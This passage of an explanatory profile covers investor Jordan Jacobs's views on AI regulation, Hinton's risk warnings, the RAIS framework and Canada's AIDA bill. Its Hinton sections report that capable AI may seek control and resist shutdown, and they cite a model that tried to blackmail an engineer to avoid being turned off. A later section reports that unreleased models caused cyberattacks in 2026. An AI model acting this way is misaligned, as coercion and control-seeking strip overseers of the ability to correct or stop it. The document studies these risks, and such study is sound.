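# Jordan Jacobs's public views on AI regulation and risk

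## Who Jordan Jacobs is and why he welcomed regulation in 2023

Jordan Jacobs is co-founder and managing partner of Radical Ventures, a Toronto venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He trained as a lawyer, built and sold an AI start-up, and helped found a research institute and write Canada's national AI strategy. Since 2023 he has made a few public remarks about how governments should regulate AI, about a federal bill that would have regulated it, and about the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI. The remarks are short, and most are single answers in interviews about investing. Jacobs's work and business associates matter a good deal in interpreting them.

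### Career and ties to Hinton

Jacobs studied at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto and started out as a technology and entertainment lawyer, according to Radical Ventures' biography of him, *Jordan Jacobs*. In RBC's autumn 2023 podcast *Forging Canada's path in a future filled with AI*, he said he became interested in AI while running a media company, when he began reading about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Hinton's circle was doing much of that work nearby. Jacobs sold his law practice and went into business with Tomi Poutanen, who had studied with Hinton in the 1990s, and others. Their first hire came from Hinton's lab.

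That venture led to Layer 6, which made prediction software for banks. TD Bank bought the company in January 2018, fifteen months after it launched, and made Jacobs the bank's chief AI officer (PSP Investments, *Radical Ventures Launches USD $350 Million VC Fund focused on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

By then he had experience of persuading governments. In 2016 he, Poutanen and a group of researchers met weekly across the hall from Hinton's office to plan what became the Vector Institute, a non-profit AI research centre. According to *The Vector Institute at five* (Balakrishnan, 2022), Ed Clark, a former chief executive of TD, took up the idea, and Jacobs met with the Ontario government within a week. Jacobs recalled a three-hour meeting at which he felt like a murder witness under questioning. Vector opened in March 2017 with federal, provincial and corporate money. Jacobs sat on its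 board, and Hinton was one of its founding scientists. The federal budget that March set aside $125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy* links to lobbying by universities, start-ups and large companies. Jacobs helped write the strategy and is a director of CIFAR, the research organisation that runs it for the government.

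So his first dealings with the government over AI were about getting it to fund research and keep talented people in Canada, and regulation came up later.

Radical began in 2017 as a small seed fund and raised its first large fund, of US$350 million, in May 2019. That year it also made the first investment in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses, and Jacobs sits on Cohere's board, as U of T News' *Jordan Jacobs on AI's 'profound' implications, responsible development* reports. Hinton has also invested in Cohere, and a newsletter that Radical published in the autumn of 2023 describes him as an "investor in Radical Ventures". *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that Radical and the American firm Khosla Ventures led a financing in December 2026 in which Hinton was one of more than 200 individual investors.

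These ties give Jacobs good personal and commercial reasons not to quarrel with Hinton in public. Hinton is himself an investor, with money in some of the companies whose technology he warns about.

### What Radical stands to gain

A venture capital firm invests money raised mostly from limited partners, usually pension funds, banks and other institutions. It buys minority stakes in young companies and hopes to sell those stakes years later for much more. The limited partners get most of the profit and the firm keeps a share. Limited partners typically commit their money for about a decade and don't choose the individual investments, so asking the firm hard questions is one of the few ways they can exercise control.

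A law passed halfway through that decade can change what a stake is worth, which is reason enough for them to ask about regulation. Radical's limited partners have a further reason, since several of them manage public pensions and have reputations to protect. CPP Investments, which invests the money of the Canada Pension Plan, is a cornerstone investor in Radical's 2019 fund. Around the middle of 2023 it interviewed Jacobs for its own staff, and CPP Investments' *Views on Artificial Intelligence (AI) with Jordan Jacobs* lists "emerging regulation" among the subjects. One of its directors was at about that time a fellow on a World Economic Forum project on responsible investing in AI, CPP Investments notes, and the two organisations went on to publish a playbook on the subject, which is the topic of the World Economic Forum's *What role do investors have in ensuring AI is safe?*

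Jacobs has a financial interest in AI regulation because Radical makes money if AI companies grow. By July 2023 the firm had done 74 deals, half of them with companies headquartered in Canada and nearly as many with American ones. A venture fund also depends on a few large successes. Jacobs said big winners usually make up 10 or 20 per cent of a portfolio and suggested that Radical's share might be 35 or 40 per cent. A rule that hurt one company of Cohere's size could therefore matter more to Radical than one that hurt a dozen small companies.

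In September 2026, Radical announced a new fund to which pension funds, banks and others had already committed well over US$1 billion (Scott, 2026, *Radical Ventures launches Canada's largest VC fund with $1-billion USD first close*). Jacobs said its purpose was to supply the capital that Canadian AI companies need to stay in the country as they grow.

Regulation could help someone in Jacobs's position, even though compliance costs money and burdens small companies most. Radical's companies sell to banks, drug makers and hospitals, and such cautious customers may buy more readily once they know what the law requires. Jacobs gave an example in 2023, though not in answer to a question about regulation. Unlearn, one of Radical's companies, builds "digital twins" of patients, computer models that stand in for the people who would otherwise receive a placebo in a drug trial. He mentioned its regulatory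 approvals in the United States and Europe as a selling point, alongside the deals it was signing.

### His earlier statements

Jacobs had touched on AI policy at least once before regulation became a popular subject. At the Elevate festival in Toronto in 2018, he argued that Canada could lead a third AI "ecosystem" beside those of the United States and China. To do so, it would have to extend its lead in research, become a commercial centre, and lead in "AI for good" by developing ethical AI and policies to match. IT Business' *Jordan Jacobs, co-founder of Vector Institute on Canada as a global AI* reports that his practical proposals were easier immigration for students and their families, more technology education, shared health data, and tax incentives for investment. None of these would restrict what an AI company may do. The article presents the ethical policies as a national ambition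 and gives no details of them.

One might next expect to find Jacobs's views at Collision, a large technology conference held in Toronto in June 2023. ChatGPT was seven months old, Hinton was on the programme to talk about the dangers of AI, and several investors used their sessions to push back. *Artificial intelligence takes centre stage at Collision tech conference in Toronto* (Deschamps, 2023), a Canadian Press report, quotes Sarah Guo, founder of the investment firm Conviction, as saying she would be "extremely disappointed" if governments regulated AI before there had been time to see its impact. It also reports that the investor Elad Gil warned against overregulation. Arjun Sethi of Tribe Capital told BetaKit, in *AI risks*, that regulation should not focus on preventing an event that is very unlikely to happen.

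On 27 June, two and a half weeks before he spoke about regulation, Jacobs discussed the value of AI companies on a panel. "I think Cohere is cheap," he said, according to Worth's *Is AI the New Tech Bubble*. Reuters put the company's value at US$2.2 billion at the time. He expected only three or four companies to supply the AI in all the world's software, and thought several of them could be worth more than $100 billion. These remarks show how much he thought was at stake commercially. Press accounts of the panel include no comment from him on regulation, so they don't show whether he shared the view of the investors who dismissed the risks that week or of those who took them seriously.

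### The July 2023 interview

Jacobs's first substantial statement on regulating AI appeared on 14 July 2023 in The Logic, a Canadian business news site. *Radical's Jordan Jacobs on investing in AI before its breakout moment—and after* (Hemmadi, 2023) is an edited conversation, mostly about investing. Regulation comes up in the last question, when Hemmadi asked whether governance was "in the air" on the boards where Jacobs sat and among his limited partners.

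Jacobs said that it was, and that limited partners had asked about it much more in the previous two or three months than a year earlier. He said this was because ChatGPT had shown everyone what AI might do, and because "key people", both researchers and people in industry, had been talking about the need for regulation. He didn't name any of them, though Hinton was by then the best known. He didn't mention boards in the published answer.

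Jacobs said Radical was "heavily engaged" in discussions with governments, giving its views and putting officials in touch with companies and academics who had their own. "I think this is a good thing," he said, adding that "good clear regulation that is consistent across geographies will foster excellent outcomes". He said AI would help to cure cancers and deal with climate change, and that some of this was already happening. So he thought it was important to "regulate and mitigate the bad uses of it" and to support the beneficial ones.

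Jacobs's comments on regulation take up only a few sentences at the end of a long interview, but they are friendlier to it than anything Guo or Gil had said at Collision. He did not ask governments to wait or call the worries overblown. He spoke while Radical was raising a new US$550 million fund, when prospective limited partners would have been among his most attentive readers. An investor whose clients have started asking about governance has good reason to sound at ease with the subject. His view may still be sincere, but the interview is weak evidence of how much regulation he would accept once it began to burden his companies.

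His reasoning is also a little unusual because it started from AI's benefits, whereas people who call for regulation generally start from the harm they want to prevent. He argued that because AI could improve lives "at an unprecedented scale", it was important to control its misuse. He did not spell out the link, but he probably thought serious misuse would turn the public or governments against AI and delay the cures. On that reading, regulation is largely meant to protect the technology's prospects, and a rule that slowed beneficial work would be a failure even if it also prevented some harm.

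### What the answer commits him to

Two positions follow from what he said, although he gave neither of them a name.

One is use-based regulation, meaning rules aimed at what people do with AI rather than how developers build a model or how capable it is. Cohere's customers can use its language models to improve a search engine or draft advertising copy. If a customer used the same model to screen job applicants, use-based rules might require testing the screening tool for discrimination, but they would not require this of the copywriting tool. Medicine already works roughly like this, since health regulators judge a product by what it does for patients. The approach suits a firm like Radical fairly well, because many duties would fall on whoever puts a model to a sensitive use, and a company that only supplies the model could have lighter ones.

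The other is international consistency. By early 2024, in Torys' *Demonstrating value in the AI startup race* (2024), Jacobs was using the word "interoperable", which is a slightly weaker standard. Interoperable rules don't have to resemble one another, as long as a company can meet them all without building a separate product or legal structure for each country. Ubenwa, a Montreal start-up that Radical backed in 2022, shows why an investor would care. It analyses babies' cries for signs of illness, and *The people to watch in Canadian AI* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that it planned to seek clearance from both the American and the Canadian health authorities. The two agencies' rules would be interoperable if both accepted the same clinical evidence, even if the statutes differed, and this would save an eleven-person company from paying for two sets of trials.

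Neither position settles how strict the rules should be, since countries can agree on strict standards as easily as on loose ones. In practice, a smaller country that insists on consistency tends to follow a larger one, so how strict its rules are depends heavily on which one it follows. In the summer of 2023, the European Union was working on a broad AI law that would ban certain uses, while the United States had no general AI law. A Canadian rule could not closely match both, and Jacobs did not say in July which of them he had in mind.

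### What it leaves open

He also did not say which uses were bad. Fraud is an easy case, but live facial recognition is harder. Canadian rights advocates wanted it banned and criticized the government's AI bill, then before Parliament, for not banning it, while police forces would presumably consider it beneficial. A hiring tool that saves employers time but quietly disadvantages some applicants is both beneficial and bad. Most of the difficulty in writing use-based law is deciding cases like these, and sorting uses into bad and beneficial assumes that somebody has already decided them.

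He also did not say who should enforce the rules. This was under debate in Canada, where one complaint about the bill was that it put the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry in charge of enforcement. He described Radical as heavily engaged with governments but did not say which ones or what the firm was telling them.

The largest gap concerns the most capable models. Four days before the interview appeared, Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* against proposals to license and closely monitor AI models, because such controls would probably be counterproductive and would concentrate power. Some months later, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) took the other side in *Frontier AI Regulation*, calling for strong oversight, reporting requirements and risk management for the most advanced systems. The disagreement is largely about where the danger comes from.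 Rules on use can address the danger if it comes from what people choose to do with AI. But if a sufficiently capable model is dangerous in itself, because a thief could copy it or its developers cannot reliably control it, a rule that applies only once somebody uses the model may come too late.

Jacobs's answer is compatible with either side. He wanted governments to regulate bad uses, which does not rule out further duties for the developers of powerful models, and he neither proposed nor opposed such duties. He had a stake in the question because Cohere was, by his own count, one of perhaps three or four companies that would supply this technology to the world, and a licensing scheme for advanced models would quite possibly have covered it. It is unclear whether that would have hurt Cohere, because a licence costs money but also keeps out competitors that cannot afford one.

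## How he responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings

In early May 2023, Hinton left Google and began warning in a series of interviews that AI might eventually take control away from people. The week Hinton resigned, Jacobs's firm published an interview with him, and Jacobs has since moderated two public conversations with him.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton begins with how computers learn. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Developers can run thousands of copies of the same network, show each copy different data, and combine the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains what the others learned. Hinton compares this to 10,000 people who each read a different book and then all know what is in every book.

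People can't share knowledge the way digital copies do because no two brains have the same wiring. One person has to say something, and the listener has to work out what to change in their own head. Brindle, in *Geoffrey Hinton*, quotes Hinton as saying that a sentence conveys a few hundred bits of information, while digital copies share trillions of bits each time they exchange what they know. On those figures, each exchange between digital copies conveys billions of times more information than a sentence.

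Hinton came to this view through a setback in his own research. He had been trying to design learning methods for cheap, low-power hardware that works more like a brain, but his method did much worse than the standard one when he scaled it up. Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-4, both large language models, appeared at about the same time. For fifty years he had assumed that artificial networks would improve as they became more like biological ones, and he now suspected that digital networks might be better.

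Hinton also argued that a system with a big task has to set itself smaller ones, as a traveller going to Europe must first get to an airport. Having more control helps with almost any task, so he expected capable systems to seek it whatever their developers asked them to do. If they are also much more intelligent than people, he said, "We won't be able to stop them." He thought the only safe course would be to make sure that they never want control. He had some hope of this, because machines did not evolve by competing with one another and their makers can decide what they are like.

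Some parts of this argument are stronger than others. Copies of a model do share what they learn, but knowing a great deal doesn't alone make a system good at long-term planning. The claim about sub-goals is more open to dispute, since a system with a narrow task and a fixed budget may gain little from extra control. The final part assumes that intelligence brings power, but the people who own the data centres and pay for the electricity have another kind of power. Hinton spoke of "huge uncertainty" and told his audience not to take anything he said too seriously.

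Hinton has repeated the argument many times. In a July 2025 interview, reported in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he added that a system would try to preserve itself because it cannot finish a task once switched off. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity within 20 years at about 20 per cent, and called such numbers "gut feelings". His interviewer raised the objections of Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. LeCun thinks that today's language models understand too little of the world to be very dangerous, and that designers would have to build bad intentions into them. Hinton replied that the models were improving in every area LeCun had named. He also cited a model that had tried to blackmail an engineer about to turn it off, although nobody had trained it to do so.

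Fortune also reports that Hinton sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity after superintelligence arrives. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the one he gave in July 2025, which had a different starting point. His ideas about a remedy have become more specific. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2025 he said companies should give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would want to protect people. In March 2026 he warned that large technology companies were putting profit ahead of safety.

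### Radical's interview in May 2023

Aaron Brindle, Radical's partner responsible for public affairs, conducted its May 2023 interview with Hinton, so the questions cannot be treated as Jacobs's. Brindle asked whether research on applying AI to problems such as climate change, diabetes and cancer should stop.

Hinton thought it "completely unrealistic" to expect anyone to slow progress deliberately when the possible benefits were so great and countries were competing. He said he would hate to see the helpful applications slowed. But he also wanted "efforts on a comparable scale" to understand and prevent bad outcomes, and he wished he had sensible advice on how to prevent a takeover.

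The first half of that answer is very convenient for a firm that invests in AI. But Brindle had asked about medical and climate research, which hardly anybody was proposing to stop, and not about building ever more capable general-purpose models, which was what worried Hinton. Hinton was also predicting how companies and governments would behave, so he could have thought a slowdown unrealistic and still wanted one.

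Taken literally, the second half would be a large commitment for the industry, with roughly as many researchers and as much computing power devoted to safety as to making AI more capable. When Brindle asked Hinton what guidance he had for researchers, he told them to think hard about which of those two activities needed creative people more.

### The Toronto event in October 2023

On 4 October 2023, Jacobs moderated a conversation in Toronto between Hinton and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Li built ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that Hinton's students used in 2012 to show how well neural networks could recognize objects. The event opened Radical's annual course for researchers who want to start companies. Thousands of people watched, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li draw thousands to talk*.

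Jacobs called both guests friends. He thanked Hinton as an investor, and Li was a scientific partner at Radical Ventures. The fullest account of what they said, Coconote's *Insights from Radical AI Founders Event*, is a machine-made transcript that doesn't name the speakers. The speakers address one another often enough to make clear who is talking in the relevant passages, but the exact wording is less certain.

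Much of the hour covered the history of the field. Jacobs suggested that Hinton had left Google largely to speak freely. Hinton called this "the media story" and said he was old and tired and wanted to watch Netflix. When the conversation turned to risk shortly afterwards, Jacobs asked him what his concern was, what he had hoped to accomplish by voicing it, and whether it had worked. Hinton discussed job losses, fake news and "battle robots" before existential risk, which he said was the one he was worried about.

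Li, not Jacobs, disputed this. She separated extinction from the other risks on Hinton's list, which she called catastrophic. She considered extinction an interesting question for universities and think tanks, but thought weapons, disinformation and lost jobs were much more real and needed the smartest people. She pointed out that building a nuclear weapon takes uranium or plutonium, engineering and skilled staff as well as a theory. She seems to have meant that dangerous technology depends on people at many stages, which gives society chances to step in. Hinton answered that he had thought the same for many years, when he believed the danger was a long way off.

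Jacobs then steered the conversation towards good news. He said leading researchers had begun to focus on these problems and governments were "actually taking it seriously". He asked whether Hinton was optimistic about that, and Hinton said he was. Hinton agreed with Li that the catastrophic risks were "more urgent", particularly in 2024, the year of the American election that Li had just mentioned. (The start of his sentence is garbled in the transcript, but the context leaves little doubt about which risks he meant.) He was conceding a point about timing, and did not say that extinction had become less likely or mattered less.

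Li then argued that regulation was most urgent where AI reaches the public as a product or service. She wanted governments to update their existing rules for medicine, finance and transport instead of creating an entirely new framework. Her position was close to what Jacobs had told Hemmadi in July about regulating "bad uses", but Jacobs didn't respond to it on stage and moved on to his closing questions.

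He gave his own opinions while introducing one of those questions. He said AI would help cure cancer and diabetes, mitigate climate change, and invent new materials for energy, aerospace and drugs. He called this "one of the most extraordinary moments in human history" and urged the students to go after the most ambitious problems they could find. He also mentioned "limiting the negatives", in half a sentence. Brindle's question in May had also included cancer, diabetes and climate change, so these examples were probably part of how Radical usually talked about AI.

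Jacobs didn't argue with Hinton, but this is weak evidence of what he thought, because good moderators often keep their opinions to themselves. The opinions he did offer were nearly all about AI's benefits, which is slightly stronger evidence.

### The term-sheet clause and RAIS

Jacobs was more specific about risk during questions from the audience. The head of an AI start-up asked online how teams could be good stewards of the technology. After Li answered, Jacobs added that all of Radical's term sheets required the company to adopt responsible AI. He said some lawyers had tried to cross out the requirement and Radical had put it back.

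A term sheet is a short document setting out the conditions on which an investor will put money into a company. It is a good place to make a demand because the founders want the money and haven't yet received it. Jacobs said Radical had met 7,000 AI companies in four years and invested in about 40, so it could turn away founders who objected. But most of a term sheet is not usually binding, so a promise in it has lasting force only if the lawyers write it into the final contracts.

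Jacobs did not read out the clause or say what counted as responsible AI, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke its promise. Radical evidently cared enough about the clause to insist on it, but without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever changed what a company did.

He also said Radical would soon release a framework for judging investments. Radical released it as Responsible AI for Startups (RAIS) in London on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit. *Underwriting Responsible AI*, by Morris and Rosenberg, introduced the framework on Radical's behalf. It is a risk register, a spreadsheet that many industries use to list what might go wrong. It covers social and ethical impact, compliance with regulation, and technical risk. Each threat gets a score based on its likelihood and severity. The framework then suggests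 ways to reduce the risk, which the investor may need to budget for.

An invented example shows how such a score works. Suppose a start-up sells software that looks for tumours in chest scans, and has trained it on scans from two large city hospitals. An investor worries that it will miss tumours in scans from older machines elsewhere. On a scale of 1 to 5, the investor gives this a 4 for likelihood and a 4 for consequence, and multiplies them to get 16 out of a possible 25. If the company agrees to test the software on older machines before selling it more widely, the likelihood might fall to 2 and the score to 8. The investor may then decide to go ahead and set aside money for the tests. (The scale and the multiplication are common in risk registers generally, and the numbers are made up.)

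The result depends heavily on who fills in the spreadsheet. In *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool*, Hemmadi (2023) reports that users judge for themselves how severe a hazard is and how well a safeguard would work. Two funds could therefore use the framework properly and still score the same company quite differently. Rosenberg said RAIS was a way for investors to make sure they had considered the different risks and benefits, not a checklist. Radical did not try to set limits of acceptable risk for the whole sector or tell other funds to avoid particular applications. Leah Morris, who ran Radical's support programme for its companies, told Hemmadi that providing the capital for AI brought a responsibility, and the firm had turned down some start-ups, which Hemmadi doesn't name, over safety risks.

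Andre Rojas of the Vector Institute, which gave technical advice on the project, predicted that start-ups were more likely to adopt the tool than venture firms, which would "try to come up with their own thing, just for a branding exercise". His doubt deserves some weight because he had helped to build the tool and had good reason to promote it. Morris and Rosenberg also expected each fund to have its own version, but they hoped funds would share examples of how they had used it. Radical was taking the subject seriously compared with the American investor Marc Andreessen, who that same month had listed "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the enemies of progress.

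### What he said in 2024 and afterwards

In an interview with U of T News, the interviewer mentioned "some alarming warnings" about AI and asked Jacobs how he thought the technology was evolving. He said AI would replace or enter nearly all software within a decade, transform the economy and unlock scientific discoveries. He recalled telling his co-founder, "AI will help cure cancers. Let's help cure cancer." He did not mention the warnings. The interview is undated but evidently from 2024, because it places the launch of RAIS in the previous year.

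Much of Jacobs's answer also appears, almost word for word, in the interview he gave to the law firm Torys in early 2024. His next answer to U of T News, about the "shared responsibility" of venture investors, repeats a sentence from Morris and Rosenberg's post. These look like prepared statements that Radical used more than once, which would explain his answer without assuming that he was evading the question. They are better evidence of the firm's message than of what Jacobs thought of Hinton's argument.

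One remark Jacobs made to Torys does bear on that argument. Asked for a ten-year forecast, he said that "we may see significant leaps toward Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. He did not say such a system would arrive by 2034. Still, an investor who thinks such leaps are possible can't easily set Hinton's worry aside by saying that powerful AI is a long way off, as Hinton himself used to do. Jacobs raised the prospect after mentioning an "explosion" of scientific discovery, and did not mention any danger.

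He next moderated a public conversation with Hinton and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, in December 2025 during NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* (Jacobs, 2025) lists some of what they discussed, including Dean's undergraduate thesis on neural networks, the auction of Hinton's start-up, and Hinton's arrival at Google as a "64-year-old intern". Hinton asked whether Google regretted publishing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Dean said no. They also talked about Google's chips and the future of AI.

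Existential risk is not on the list, although Hinton had put the chance of catastrophe at about one in five five months earlier. The list is a selection, so the subject may still have come up. In a post, Hinton described the event as a talk about "the old days", which suggests that nobody had planned it as a debate about the dangers of AI.

In 2026 Jacobs was in the news mainly for raising money. On 15 September Radical Ventures (2026) announced a billion-dollar fund, which will back 12 fast-growing companies that might one day be worth a trillion dollars, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026). The same day, *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reported that talk of AI's "existential" risks had gone mainstream. No remarks by Jacobs on those risks have come to light from that year. The new fund makes the risks more pressing for Radical, because a company growing toward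 a trillion-dollar value could do far more damage than a small start-up. RAIS was designed for early-stage companies, whereas Nichols of BetaKit describes the fund's strategy as late-stage.

### Whether his remedies reach Hinton's worry

Rules on uses and careful investing are reasonable answers to misuse. A law can punish a fraudster who clones people's voices, and an investor can ask a voice-cloning company how it plans to keep fraudsters out. Hinton's worry applies even when nobody misuses AI. A laboratory might set a very capable system to work on a cancer drug, the kind of use Jacobs wants governments to support. If Hinton is right, the system would still find that more control helped it finish the job. A law that separated bad uses from beneficial ones would class the project as beneficial.

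Some recent evidence also suggests that rules on uses can come too late. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes several incidents in the summer of 2026 in which badly designed experiments at AI companies, using models they had not yet released, led to cyberattacks on the technology firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before it has any customers, though they were far from a takeover and don't prove that AI systems will generally seek control. A law could address some of this problem by counting a developer's own testing as a "use", but Jacobs has not proposed this.

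Investors are better placed in this respect because they get involved while a company is still building its product. Radical could ask how a developer isolates its models during tests and whether it can reliably shut them down, and refuse to invest if the answers were poor. It could also add these questions to RAIS. However, the technical risks Hemmadi describes mostly concern how much scientific and real-world evidence supports a product.

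The scoring method also works poorly for extinction. On the invented scale used above, an investor who thought a takeover very unlikely would give it a 1 for likelihood and a 5 for consequence. The resulting score of 5 would rank it well below the tumour software's 16, because a five-point scale can't represent a harm millions of times worse than a missed diagnosis. An investor could refuse any company whose worst case was bad enough, but that would be a threshold, and Radical chose not to recommend any. Diligence also constrains only companies that want the investor's money. A developer that Radical turns down can look for another backer, and Google doesn't need venture capital.

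In Jacobs's defence, Hinton agreed in 2023 that other risks were more urgent than the existential threat, and those are the risks that rules on how AI is used handle best. Dealing with them first is sensible as long as somebody is also working on the rest. But by July 2025, Hinton was complaining that very little was being done about the existential threat. He had earlier asked, in an interview with Radical, for safety work on a scale comparable to AI development. Neither RAIS nor the term-sheet clause, as Jacobs described it, commits a company to spending any particular amount on safety.

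Jacobs is not known to have publicly endorsed or rebutted Hinton's existential argument. He came closest to endorsing it in October 2023, when he said approvingly that researchers and governments had begun to take the problems seriously. He was referring to both Hinton's and Li's concerns, so he may have meant jobs and disinformation as much as extinction.

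## His criticism of Canada's AI bill and what happened to it

In July 2023 Jacobs welcomed regulation in general terms. A few months later the law firm Torys asked him about a specific bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), and he was much less enthusiastic. His answer is six sentences long, and no other public comment by him on the bill has been found.

### What the bill required

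The innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced AIDA in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, which also contained a new consumer privacy law. AIDA covered AI that companies developed, sold or ran in trade across provincial or national borders. It left out federal government institutions, the military and the intelligence agencies.

Most of the duties concerned "high-impact" systems. A company had to assess whether its system qualified. If so, it had to find and reduce the risks of harm and "biased output", check that its safeguards worked, keep records, and post a plain-language description online. It also had to tell the minister if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. Biased output meant, roughly, a result that unjustifiably disadvantages someone on a ground such as race or sex. Harm meant physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic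 loss to an individual, with no minimum amount.

The bill barely defined who had to do all this. The Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria "established in regulations". Regulations are rules that cabinet or a minister makes under an act without a new vote in Parliament, and nobody had yet written these. Teresa Scassa, a University of Ottawa law professor on Champagne's AI advisory council, said the government expected to need at least two more years to finish them (Hemmadi, 2023, *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa’s proposed AI law*).

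The industry minister would enforce the law unless cabinet chose someone else. He could demand records, order an audit at the company's expense, and stop the use of a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. An AI and Data Commissioner, an official in the minister's own department, would help him but would have only the powers he delegated.

### What he told Torys

Jacobs said that regulation must safeguard Canadians by ensuring that AI is "responsibly applied", but must not undermine innovation or the economic opportunities it brings. He told Torys that the draft "lacks specificity except in respect of severe penalties for AI companies and founders", which he described as "jail time and massive fines". He said it left interpretation to the minister and to "undefined future government regulations", and that this uncertainty was a risk for people building AI in Canada.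 He also said that if the law was not "interoperable" with the American regime, "founders and investment will leave Canada" and existing companies "may reincorporate in the U.S."

Jacobs was objecting to a particular draft. He did not ask Parliament to drop the bill, and he did not say what he would have put in its place.

### How vague the draft was

The complaint about vagueness is hard to dispute for the version of the bill Champagne introduced. Besides the missing definition, it left regulations to settle what counted as material harm, when a company could justify a biased result, and how it had to assess its risks. Jacobs was slightly imprecise in saying that interpretation fell to the minister. Cabinet would have set the criteria for high-impact systems, while the minister alone could have made only narrower rules on matters such as record-keeping and notices. The distinction would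 probably not have mattered to a founder planning a product.

By the time the interview appeared, however, the government had offered a good deal more detail. In late November 2023 Champagne sent amendments to the House of Commons industry committee. His covering letter, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, acknowledged that the most consistent request had been for clarity. The amendments defined high-impact systems by seven kinds of use:

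- decisions about employment
- decisions about who gets a service, at what cost and in what order
- identifying people from biometric data, or judging their behaviour or state of mind
- moderating and ranking online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- policing

This would have answered some practical questions for Radical's companies. The list included tools for ranking job applicants but excluded medical devices, which Health Canada already regulates, so Ubenwa's software for analysing babies' cries would probably not have been on it. The changes would also have demanded more of Cohere, one of Radical's most valuable holdings. Its language models would almost certainly have counted as "general-purpose systems", which the original bill did not mention. Before releasing such a system, a developer would have had to assess the foreseeable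 harms, set up safeguards and test them. It would also have had to make its best efforts to ensure that people could recognize the output as AI-generated, and get a third party to assess its compliance.

The duties would have begun only when a system reached the market or went into use. The department's guide to the amendments said companies would not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development. The duties would probably not have covered experiments like those of summer 2026, in which unreleased models attacked outside systems.

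The amendments were much clearer about which systems the law covered than about what companies had to do. Most duties on general-purpose systems still depended on future regulations, and Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, objected that the act contained no principles to guide whoever wrote them. He also thought the seven categories were far too broad, since "services" could include insurance, banking and most of what people do online. According to the department's guide, a low-risk use within a category would need correspondingly little effort, but Sookman replied that the guide had no legal force.

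The amendments changed the minister's role less. They gave the commissioner the power to investigate. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have had to refuse and explain why in writing. But the commissioner would still have worked in the minister's department, and the minister would still have decided whether to order a company to fix or withdraw a system.

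Jacobs was therefore right about the bill then before Parliament, since the committee had not adopted the amendments, and partly right about the version the government wanted. He did not mention the amendments, but he may not have seen them when he gave the interview, which Torys published in its winter 2024 issue.

### Who could have gone to prison

The bill had two groups of offences, and only one could lead to prison. The table gives the maximum penalties when prosecutors used the more serious of two procedures. For companies, the limit was the greater of the two amounts.

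| Offence | State of mind required | Maximum for a company | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaching the duties described above, or obstructing or misleading the minister | None stated for a breach of duty; due diligence was a defence | $10 million or 3% of global revenue | A fine set by the court |
| Using illegally obtained personal information to develop or run an AI system | Knowing or believing that somebody had obtained it illegally | $25 million or 5% of global revenue | A fine, prison for up to five years less a day, or both |
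| Releasing a system that causes serious physical or psychological harm, or substantial property damage | Knowing that such harm was likely, or being reckless about it | $25 million or 5% of global revenue | A fine, prison for up to five years less a day, or both |
| Releasing a system that causes an individual substantial economic loss | Intending to defraud the public and cause the loss | $25 million or 5% of global revenue | A fine, prison for up to five years less a day, or both |

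Jacobs was right that founders could face prison, but the offences that carried prison did not depend on the undefined regulations. A founder who wrongly decided that a system was not high-impact risked a fine, and could avoid conviction by showing due diligence. Jacobs mentioned jail in the same sentence as the undefined regulations, which could wrongly suggest that a founder might go to prison for misreading a rule that nobody had written yet.

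His worry is most justified for recklessness, which in criminal law usually means seeing a risk and taking it anyway. If a company launched a companion chatbot after its own tests showed that it sometimes encouraged distressed users to hurt themselves, and a user then came to serious harm, a prosecutor could plausibly bring a case against the executive who approved the launch. The bill did not define serious psychological harm, so the founder of a consumer chatbot company had some reason to be nervous, and more than the founder of a company selling search software to banks.

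"Massive" is a fair description of the fines, at least for small companies. The maximum for a breach of a company's duties was $10 million or 3 per cent of revenue, whichever was greater, so a start-up with $2 million in annual revenue could in theory owe $10 million. The 3 per cent figure would set the maximum only for companies with revenue above roughly $333 million. A court could have imposed much less than the maximum. Sookman thought the penalties were disproportionate compared with those in Canada's consumer product and food and drug laws, and the November amendments did not change them.

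### Whether founders would leave

Later events can roughly test only one part of Jacobs's answer, his prediction about departures. AIDA died in January 2025. If it had been a major reason for founders to leave, fewer should have left afterwards.

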